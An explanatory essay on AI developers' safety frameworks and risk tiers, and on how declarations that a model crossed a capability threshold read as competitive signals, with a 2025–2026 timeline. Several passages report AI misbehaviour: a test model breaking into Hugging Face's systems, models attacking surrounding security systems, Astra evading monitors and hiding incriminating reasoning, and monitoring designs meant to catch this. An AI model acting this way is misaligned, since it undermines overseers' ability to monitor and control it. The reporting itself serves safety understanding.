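# Public announcements that an AI model has crossed a safety-framework capability threshold, read as competitive signals

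## Risk tiers, capability thresholds and signals

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what protections it will add once a model has them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the first one in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve companies with such documents, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Since May 2025, several developers have also announced that a particular model has reached a level described in their framework, or that they can't be sure it hasn't. Rivals, investors and governments read these safety notices too, as news about how capable a company's models are.

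Each framework relies on capability thresholds, which describe levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The dangers are extreme. OpenAI reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The safeguards are mostly of two kinds. Deployment measures stop users from getting dangerous help from a model. Security measures stop thieves from copying the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and running it without the developer's filters. A risk tier is the named level, such as ASL-3 or High, that a developer assigns to a model, and it determines which safeguards the model needs.

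Writing all this down in advance was meant to put pressure on the companies. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, explains that the hope was that a company would hurry to build certain protections if it had publicly said that training a model with certain abilities was unsafe without them. The frameworks are voluntary, though California and the European Union now have their own rules. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document on how its practices line up with those rules, and kept its older framework as the foundation.

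### How a developer places a model in a tier

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It tests every frontier model it plans to release, as well as major AI agents that only its own staff will use. If it thinks a model could pose a severe risk before release, it also tests a version partway through development.

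The tests are mostly automated. OpenAI runs them on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, with the best tools available, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of the system. For each test, it sets in advance a score that would indicate the model may have reached a threshold. It treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since someone may later find a better way to draw them out.

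Staff then compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The panel can conclude that the model did or didn't cross the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a round of testing by outside experts. It makes what OpenAI calls a holistic judgment on all the available evidence, and no score automatically determines the result, so two reasonable panels could choose different tiers based on the same scores.

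If the model crossed a threshold, the panel also reviews a report on the safeguards, covering how the harm could occur and how well the protections work. It sends a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. Finally, for major releases, OpenAI promises to publish what it tested, what it found in each area, why it released the model and, for a model above the High threshold, what safeguards it has in place. Most of this goes into a system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model. OpenAI may redact or summarize it to protect safety or trade secrets.

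In practice the steps overlap. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, and it can also warn the public early. It first warned about GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, almost four weeks before the release. At that stage outsiders cannot test the model and must rely on what the company says.

Anthropic's process is similar. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's experts draft a risk report and collect criticism of it from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for development and release. They report the decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a say in who sits on the board. In some cases Anthropic must also obtain a public review by outside experts, who have no veto. Neither company needs an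 independent evaluator's agreement to place a model in a tier or to decide that it doesn't belong there.

### The tiers and how they have changed

Anthropic calls its tiers AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter protections at higher levels. ASL-2 was the baseline for all its models until May 2025. It includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and defending the weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 is meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic described the first version as filters that check conversations in real time for weapons-related content, and more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. In March 2025 Anthropic added thresholds that would require protections stricter than ASL-3, but it also dropped a commitment to define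 the tests for each new level by the time it had models at the level below.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The earlier version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic also stopped listing controls for future levels, and now uses "ASL" only for protections it already maintains. The latest revision, version 3.4, took effect in July 2026.

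Under the old policy, Anthropic announced each move to a new level separately. Now it publishes a risk report every three to six months that discusses whether it believes it has crossed a threshold. It must also publish a separate analysis within 30 days if it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks, of sabotage by the AI or of automated research, than any it has analyzed before. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research institute GovAI welcomes the extra transparency but points out that the disclosures still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI also worries that other companies will treat the rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

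OpenAI has had two risk tiers, High and Critical, since it dropped "low" and "medium" in April 2025. High is for abilities that significantly increase an existing danger. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches High if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from beginning to end. Critical is for abilities that create dangers with no ready precedent, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI may not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and some security controls apply earlier. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what the Critical safeguards would be.

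OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On August 7, 2026, it announced that Astra might be at that level. On August 18, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment and to fit more capable models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite, and others now use that term too. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models, and another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into its systems during testing.) Two weeks after the August 18 post, OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, still using the 2025 definitions. In late September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework" for the safety documentation that it thinks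 developers should complete before they continue a large training run.

Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels as those at which, without protective measures, a model "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" (quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). From the beginning, Google DeepMind (2024) paired them with early-warning evaluations, which are meant to raise an alert while a model is still approaching a level, leaving time to prepare. An alert is therefore a weaker claim than a crossing. The company has revised its framework three times. The September 2025 version added a level for harmful manipulation, meaning models that someone could use to change people's beliefs and behavior on a large scale. In April 2026, the company updated its account of the framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) to add another type, tracked capability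 levels, in some domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter review, judges the April version an improvement but finds its new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on the company's internal judgment.

Some commitments in the frameworks also depend on competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided that it rigorously confirms the facts, publicly acknowledges the change, doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than the other developer. Anthropic will delay development as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. This commitment lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer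 believes it has a significant lead. A developer that follows either framework has to track what its competitors' models can do, and competitors' declarations are one source of that information.

### The "cannot rule out" rule

A developer can apply a tier without finding that the model belongs in it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, it wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed those protections. Its policy at the time required the higher standard unless Anthropic had shown that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic added that it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

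OpenAI's 2025 framework has no rule in quite those words, but the company has reasoned the same way. Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025), a short Bloomberg item from that December, reported that the company had begun to plan as though its new models could pose a High risk. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the August announcement about Astra, said that OpenAI "cannot rule out" the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published 25 days later, was the first to state that the model meets the threshold. Headlines tend to blur these two quite different statements.

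Suppose, for example, that a developer applies the higher tier whenever it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the model is over the threshold. (The number is invented, because the frameworks don't give one.) An outsider who hears the declaration learns that the developer puts the chance above 5%, which could mean 10% or 95%. A finding that the model did cross the threshold would rule out most of that range.

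A precautionary declaration also depends on how good the developer's tests are. Once a model gets nearly everything right on an easy test, that test can no longer show that the model is far from dangerous, and a developer without a harder test will have to make the declaration. A competitor with an equally capable model and a better test might be able to rule out that its model has crossed the threshold, and so make no declaration.

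### What an audience can learn from a declaration

In economics, a signal is an action from which others can infer something that its sender knows and they do not. In Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the action is getting a degree. Employers can't see directly how able an applicant is, but if studying is easier for able people, more of them will find a degree worth the effort, and employers can reasonably pay graduates more. This works even if the applicant learned nothing useful. It does require a degree to be harder for less able people, because if it were equally easy for everyone, everyone would get one and employers would learn nothing from it.

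Cheap talk is a message that the speaker can send without expense or penalty and that the listener can't check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the standard analysis, shows that such a message can convey less as the two sides' interests move apart. A taxi driver believes a passenger about the destination because both want to get there. A house buyer has much less reason to believe an estate agent who says another couple is about to make an offer.

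With verifiable disclosure, the sender can keep quiet but can't lie, because evidence comes with the message. A used-car seller, for example, can show a mechanic's report or withhold it. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), explained why buyers come to treat silence as bad news. Sellers with the best reports show them. Buyers conclude that the remaining cars are worse than average, so sellers with the next-best reports gain by showing theirs, and so on down to the worst. This requires that buyers know a report exists and that showing it has no downside beyond what buyers learn from it. Both conditions may fail for AI developers, because a silent company may never have run the test, and publishing the details of a dangerous ability can help attackers or competitors.

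A single declaration can combine cheap talk, costly signals and checkable evidence. The bare statement that a model may be over a threshold is close to cheap talk, at least until outsiders can test the model. The safeguards cost money. OpenAI said its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, and it stopped some training for two weeks. Some of the evidence can be checked, such as the two previously unknown software flaws that Astra found and OpenAI reported to the software's maintainers. But the safeguards may not meet Spence's condition, because there is no obvious reason why filters and pauses should cost less for a developer whose model really is dangerous. Paying for them is therefore better evidence of how seriously a company takes its framework than of what its model can do.

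An audience might conclude from a declaration that the model is dangerous, that the developer is ahead of its rivals, or that the developer is careful. Any of these can be true without the others, though people often conflate them. OpenAI measures its High threshold for biology against the tools available in 2021, so a company a year behind the leader can still cross it. A company with the best model for writing software can be ahead overall and have nothing to declare about weapons. A cautious developer will apply a tier to a model that turns out not to need it, and the most capable model in the world may go undeclared because a careless developer hasn't run the tests.

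## What the developers announced, 2025 to 2026

Few of the announcements that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made between May 2025 and September 2026 were outright findings. In most cases the developer applied stronger safeguards while still unsure whether the model needed them. The main announcements were:

| Date | Developer | Model | Domain | Tier or level | Found or not ruled out | Product released with it? |
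|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22, 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | ASL-3 | Not ruled out | Yes |
| June 18, 2025 | OpenAI | Upcoming models | Biology | High | Expected | No |
| July 17, 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | High | Not ruled out | Yes |
| August 1, 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Critical capability level | Alert reached, level not ruled out | Yes |
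| August 7, 2025 | OpenAI | gpt-5-thinking | Biology and chemistry | High | Not ruled out | Yes |
| November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | Cybersecurity | Critical capability level | Alert reached, level ruled out | Yes |
| December 10, 2025 | OpenAI | Upcoming models | Cybersecurity | High | Possible | No |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | First model treated as High in this domain | Cybersecurity | High | "Treated as" High | Yes |
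| August 7, 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity | Critical | Not ruled out | No |
| September 1, 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity | Critical | Found | No, release came two days later |

### Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, May 2025

Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next top model before it knew how well the model would perform or whether it would need them. The previous one, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold to stay under ASL-2, but it had improved on tasks related to biological weapons, and the company expected later models to approach or cross the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report that accompanied Claude Opus 4, gives two reasons for the decision. The company wanted the protections in place before they became mandatory, and it expected the first version to need fixing. The ASL-3 declaration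 therefore resulted partly from planning and partly from Opus 4's test results.

A model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic compares what people can achieve with the model's help to what they could achieve with the tools of 2023. It focused on biology, where it thought the largest disasters were possible. It ran no chemical tests itself and relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for the nuclear and radiological tests.

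In the system card for Opus 4, Anthropic distinguished between "rule-out" tests, where a low score shows that a model is below a threshold, and "rule-in" tests, where a high score shows that it has crossed. Rule-in tests are much harder to run, since they usually require trials with people. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, and a high score on those doesn't settle whether the model has crossed the threshold.

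The most concrete evidence came from a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans on the key steps. The average score was 25% for the control group, 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4 (a less capable model that Anthropic released alongside Opus 4), and 63% for the group with Opus 4. Anthropic reported an "uplift", the ratio of assisted to control scores, of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

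Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, and all the participants still made critical errors, but Anthropic thought the result was too close to 2.8 to rule out a need for ASL-3. That seems reasonable for such a small trial. Anthropic reported a spread of 13 percentage points around each group's average, and the uplift would have been 2.8 if the Opus 4 group had averaged 70% instead of 63%.

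The upper limit was less useful because this trial could never have shown a fivefold gain. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have produced only a fourfold uplift. Anthropic also had an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. Writing a plan is only a rough stand-in for carrying it out, as Anthropic acknowledged, because a real attacker also needs materials, persistence and practical laboratory skill.

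Other tests gave similar but inconclusive results. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as grounds for concluding that a model had not crossed the threshold, and a score above 80% as grounds for concluding that it had. Given five attempts, Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the model over three days and found that it substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Anthropic was confident that the model was well short of ASL-4, which concerns help for state weapons programs.

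Opus 4 went on sale the same day, with the new filters and security controls. At first, the filters covered only biological weapons. Anthropic expected them to moderately increase the computing needed to run the model, and accepted that they would sometimes block legitimate questions. It offered rewards to outsiders who found "universal jailbreaks", which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's protections. Vetted organizations could get exemptions from some filters. Two people now had to approve access to the weights. Sonnet 4 stayed under ASL-2, so the public could also tell from the announcement which of the two new models Anthropic considered more dangerous.

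### OpenAI's High ratings in biology, June to August 2025

OpenAI issued its first warning on June 18, 2025, without releasing a product. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), the company said it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology, meaning they could give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training, enabling them to create a biological or chemical threat. Its existing models, such as o3, were still below that level. The notice gave no test results, so outsiders could not check the forecast.

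Most of the notice is about safeguards. OpenAI was training its models to explain dual-use biology in general terms while withholding the detailed laboratory instructions that a novice would need. It monitored all its products with frontier models for suspicious biological requests and could block the answers, suspend the account and, in the worst cases, contact the police. It also paired biologists with people skilled at breaking AI safeguards, because few testers had both kinds of expertise. It planned to host a biodefense summit in July for government researchers and nonprofits.

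On July 17, a month after the notice, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites, run code and carry out long research tasks. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry from the start, though it wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It reasoned that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High and each new one was a little better, so enough small improvements would take a model over the threshold even if none looked decisive. OpenAI preferred to act before it could identify which improvement did so.

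The tests gave some support to both sides. Seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a version that rarely refused requests, and rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried. They thought it could substantially help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, in places reducing days of research to minutes. It also made mistakes that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. On questions about fixing faulty laboratory protocols, the model outscored OpenAI's earlier models but not the median expert, who scored 42%. Specialists who tested whether it could help design new biological threats found no significant gain over existing resources.

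The rating covered only biology and chemistry. OpenAI found ChatGPT agent comparable to o3 in cybersecurity and below the High threshold, so the declaration did not indicate a general jump in dangerous abilities.

On August 7, OpenAI released GPT-5, which combines a fast model with a slower one that reasons at length, and uses software to choose between them for each request. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) applied the High rating to the slower model, gpt-5-thinking, again as a precaution and without definitive evidence.

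### Google's alerts, August to November 2025

A week before GPT-5's release, Google reported similar uncertainty about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that explores several lines of reasoning at once. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) states that the model had enough technical knowledge in some scenarios to set off an early-warning alert for CBRN weapons, but that Google needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level. A model reaches that level if it can significantly assist an attacker with few resources, and so substantially increase the attacker's ability to cause mass casualties.

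Google released the model anyway, with added measures to stop dangerous answers, monitor for serious misuse, and restrict abusive accounts. Google's security already met the standard its framework sets for that critical level. Google also noted that Deep Think had set off an alert for cyberattacks, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had earlier, but it was able to conclude that Deep Think was below the critical level for cybersecurity.

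By November, Google had resolved its doubt about Deep Think. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that further analysis confirmed the model was below the critical level for CBRN weapons. By Google's own judgment, then, its precautionary declaration in August turned out to be unnecessary, and anyone who had treated it as proof of a dangerous ability would have been mistaken.

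The newer Gemini 3 Pro didn't set off the CBRN alert that Deep Think had, even though it did significantly better on a set of biology questions called LAB-Bench. This may be partly because Google had revised its framework in September to define the level by the additional harm it would expect in the real world, with less emphasis on what a model knows. Experts who tested Gemini 3 Pro found that it mostly saved time and seldom gave instructions that were novel or complete enough to help an attacker much. Google kept the protections in place.

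Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold in cybersecurity. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges on one version of Google's test but completed none of the 13 on a newer version from start to finish. Google concluded that the model was below the critical level. A third-party summary, ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, reports the same result for the next version.

A developer can report a high test score without declaring that its model has crossed a threshold. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (August 2025) called the model's expert-level biology the "area of highest concern" and reported that it significantly exceeded human expert baselines. Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 had also outscored experts on a difficult set of virology questions, and Anthropic had kept it at ASL-2. By the time it tested Opus 4, Anthropic considered those questions too easy to be informative. Developers set their thresholds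 by what an attacker could do with a model's help, and exam questions measure only part of that.

### High in cybersecurity, December 2025 to February 2026

OpenAI then repeated its sequence from biology, a forecast followed by a rating. On December 10, 2025, it published *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, a notice about hacking abilities that did include scores. They came from "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later model for programming, scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected the improvement to continue, so it decided to plan as though new models could be High.

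OpenAI had given the notice to the news site Axios first. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) presented the forecast as a warning that upcoming models were "likely" to pose a high risk. That is a stronger claim than saying the company was planning as though they could, since a careful company might plan for an outcome it thinks fairly improbable.

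OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. In its September post on Astra, it gave the month but didn't name the model, and said it had strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since. The phrase "treated as" could describe either a finding or a precaution. OpenAI gave later models the same rating, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. By the summer of 2026, High was its normal cybersecurity tier for a new flagship model, so only a Critical rating would have been news.

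### Claude Mythos, April to June 2026

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its capabilities, but it's not clear that a threshold in the company's safety framework influenced the decision.

A data leak in March accidentally revealed the model to the public. Anthropic officially announced it on April 7, 2026, and called it a "step change" in capabilities. Only selected partners had access, through Project Glasswing, so that cybersecurity professionals could use the model to strengthen their defenses before attackers had anything similar. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, Fortune, 2026) reports that Anthropic had considered models of this class too dangerous to release because they were better at finding security weaknesses. The article doesn't mention the Responsible Scaling Policy or any threshold.

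The restriction also doesn't follow from the older ASL-3 rules. When Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 deployment measures in 2025, it wrote that they were meant to address only risks related to CBRN weapons, so a worry about hacking would not have triggered them. The company rewrote its policy two months before it announced Mythos, and the new version leaves more to case-by-case judgment. It is safest to treat the Mythos announcement as a restriction on safety grounds, not as a declaration in the strict sense. It still sent outsiders a similar message, that Anthropic had a model it thought too dangerous to sell to everyone.

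Two months later, on June 9, Anthropic began selling a version to the public, Claude Fable 5, and released Claude Mythos 5 to the partners who already had access to the preview. Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". When a user asks Fable 5 about certain high-risk areas, such as biology or cybersecurity, filters block its response, and in most cases the less powerful Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's early data showed that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5. The company acknowledged that the filters would block some harmless requests at first.

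By Anthropic's account, the June release reflected a change in safeguards. It doesn't mean that the company had changed its mind about the model's abilities. Anthropic described Fable 5 as more capable than any model it had previously made generally available, and charged twice as much for it as for Opus 4.8.

### GPT-6 Astra: "cannot rule out", August 7, 2026

OpenAI began making announcements about Astra while it was still dealing with the Hugging Face break-in. Astra wasn't involved in the break-in, but OpenAI's responses to the two events are hard to separate.

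On August 7, OpenAI wrote that it had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It cited several days of internal tests, along with expert assessments, that showed significant advances in hacking and in writing software with little supervision, but it published no scores. The company had again told Axios first. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were ready.

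Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

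Both conditions require autonomy as much as skill. A model that could help an expert break into a bank but needed direction at each stage would meet neither condition.

The safeguards at this point applied to OpenAI's own staff and computers, since there was no product yet. The company moved tests of the model into isolated environments, restricted its access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. Automated monitors now read the model's written reasoning, including during training, and could alert a security team to interrupt risky activity. OpenAI also promised to have government agencies and selected AI safety organizations test the model.

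### The pause in training, August 18

Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model practices tasks and a scoring system rewards it for doing well. The company used the time to strengthen its research systems, test them against attack and extend its monitoring. It wrote that the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

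The two weeks were only part of the slowdown:

- The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when OpenAI published the notice. It restarted on August 28.
- Much of the internal work with Astra also remained on hold until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems. Safety research went first.
- Some smaller experimental runs were still waiting on September 1.

OpenAI paused parts of its AI development, but its reasons are less clear. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time safety concerns had led the company to do so, and mentions the pause alongside OpenAI's commitment to stop development at Critical. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. Two weeks later, however, it said it had paused after the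 incident to secure its training systems. The August 7 halt to noncompliant work on Astra is better evidence that OpenAI was applying its framework, because the company introduced it as a direct consequence of failing to rule out Critical.

Fortune reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra posed a Critical risk. But in its own notice the same day, OpenAI said only that the model "may" meet the threshold, and it didn't announce a finding until September.

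In OpenAI's new monitoring system, small detectors checked the model's internal activity with every piece of text it produced, and passed anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a problem. If staff couldn't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were expected to stop the work.

### The finding of Critical, September 1

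On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's summary of the finding closely follows the condition about unknown flaws, but adds that Astra needs the right tools and access.

OpenAI gave three main pieces of evidence. First, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text, and it also found and used the two previously unknown flaws that OpenAI then reported. Finally, experts set Astra to work on a well-protected web browser and a well-protected operating system. In both cases it found several weaknesses and combined them into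 a working attack.

OpenAI based its conclusion on all of these results together, and no single one would have been enough. The threshold requires success against "many" critical systems, but the published examples involve a browser and an operating system, though both are very widely used. The scores also come from the version with special access for security work, which is less restricted than the one ordinary customers use. Still, working attacks on real, well-defended software are much stronger evidence than anything OpenAI had published for its High ratings in 2025. They also make the case less dependent on exam scores, which had been the weak point of several earlier declarations.

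OpenAI planned for people using Astra to attack others and for Astra taking harmful actions on its own. To reduce misuse, it trained Astra to refuse more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. To test for harmful actions by the model itself, OpenAI adapted the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems when its assigned task was too hard. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

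### The release, September 3

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after announcing the finding. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" and gives its Critical rating in the next sentence, so readers of the safety notice also saw a claim about general ability.

The public version had stricter refusals, especially for accounts OpenAI considered high-risk, and monitors that could stop the model if it seemed to be doing something unauthorized. OpenAI gave the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first and planned to widen access for defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. It warned users that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

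OpenAI also disclosed a weakness in the monitoring. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its visible reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade detection, and that Astra generally respected restrictions more than Sol did. OpenAI would have had little reason to include these results if it had only wanted to advertise the model, or only to reassure people about it.

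OpenAI later qualified some of the good news in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). On September 9 it expanded the limitations of its alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as intended, and wrote that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, and one on "dots", a set of always-on agents that use Astra, a week later.

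### Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026

Google also introduced its next powerful model to defenders first. Kovacs (2026) reported on October 1, in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, that Google was giving the model to a select group of trusted cybersecurity users through its Fairwind Program. Google announced that Argon had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use around the world.

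The public safety case came later, on October 13, when *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach to safety and security for the model. The detailed assessment is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers CBRN weapons, cybersecurity, outside testing, and the possibility that a model deliberately underperforms when it knows it is being tested. For CBRN weapons, Google assessed Argon separately against its critical capability levels and the lower tracked capability levels. Two tiers give outsiders more to interpret than one would, since a model can reach a tracked level while remaining below the critical one.

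## The view that a declaration shows who is ahead

In April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent cited it as a reason to think America would stay ahead of China in AI. He called the model a "step function change" and argued such a jump makes it "very difficult to catch up", according to Bloomberg's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026). He put the American lead at only three to six months.

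Others drew conclusions about particular companies. In *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein called Mythos "the most advanced AI model in history" and described OpenAI as "reported to be about six months behind". The policy analyst Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *New Sages Unrivalled*, called Anthropic "arguably the field's leading company", but he expected two or three American companies to have the same hacking ability within about six more weeks. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson accepted that Mythos was probably better than other models at finding and exploiting security flaws, and discussed why OpenAI had lost its lead. He had tried the public version, Claude Fable 5, by then, so he wasn't relying on the announcement alone.

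Anthropic restricted Mythos without announcing that it had crossed a threshold, but the reasoning would apply equally to a declaration in the strict sense. It has three premises:

1. A model's dangerous abilities tend to grow with its general ability.
2. The developer has seen test results that outsiders haven't.
3. A false declaration would be expensive, so developers will rarely make one.

If all three are true, anyone who hears a declaration should raise their estimate of where the developer stands.

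### Dangerous abilities and general ability

There is good evidence that dangerous and general abilities grow together. Wiblin (2026) points out in *How scary is Claude Mythos?* that Anthropic had mostly been making its models smarter and better at programming, and the hacking skills came along "somewhat incidentally". On an average of many tests, Mythos improved on its predecessor by more than twice as much as expected from the earlier trend. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, saw the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The institute considers skill at cyberattacks to be increasingly a by-product of progress in autonomy and programming.

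But the link is too weak to rank two developers who are close together. A company can also specialize a model. In June 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, and it scored 85.6% on a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws. Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). These scores don't show that OpenAI had the better model overall. Several companies can also be over the same threshold at once. A declaration is therefore better evidence that a developer is near the front than that it is in first place.

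### What the developer knows

On the day of an announcement, a developer knows far more about its model than almost anyone else. In April, Anthropic gave details of only about 1% of the flaws Mythos had found, because the rest were still unpatched. Some outsiders do get to examine a model, however. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos, including simulated multi-step attacks.

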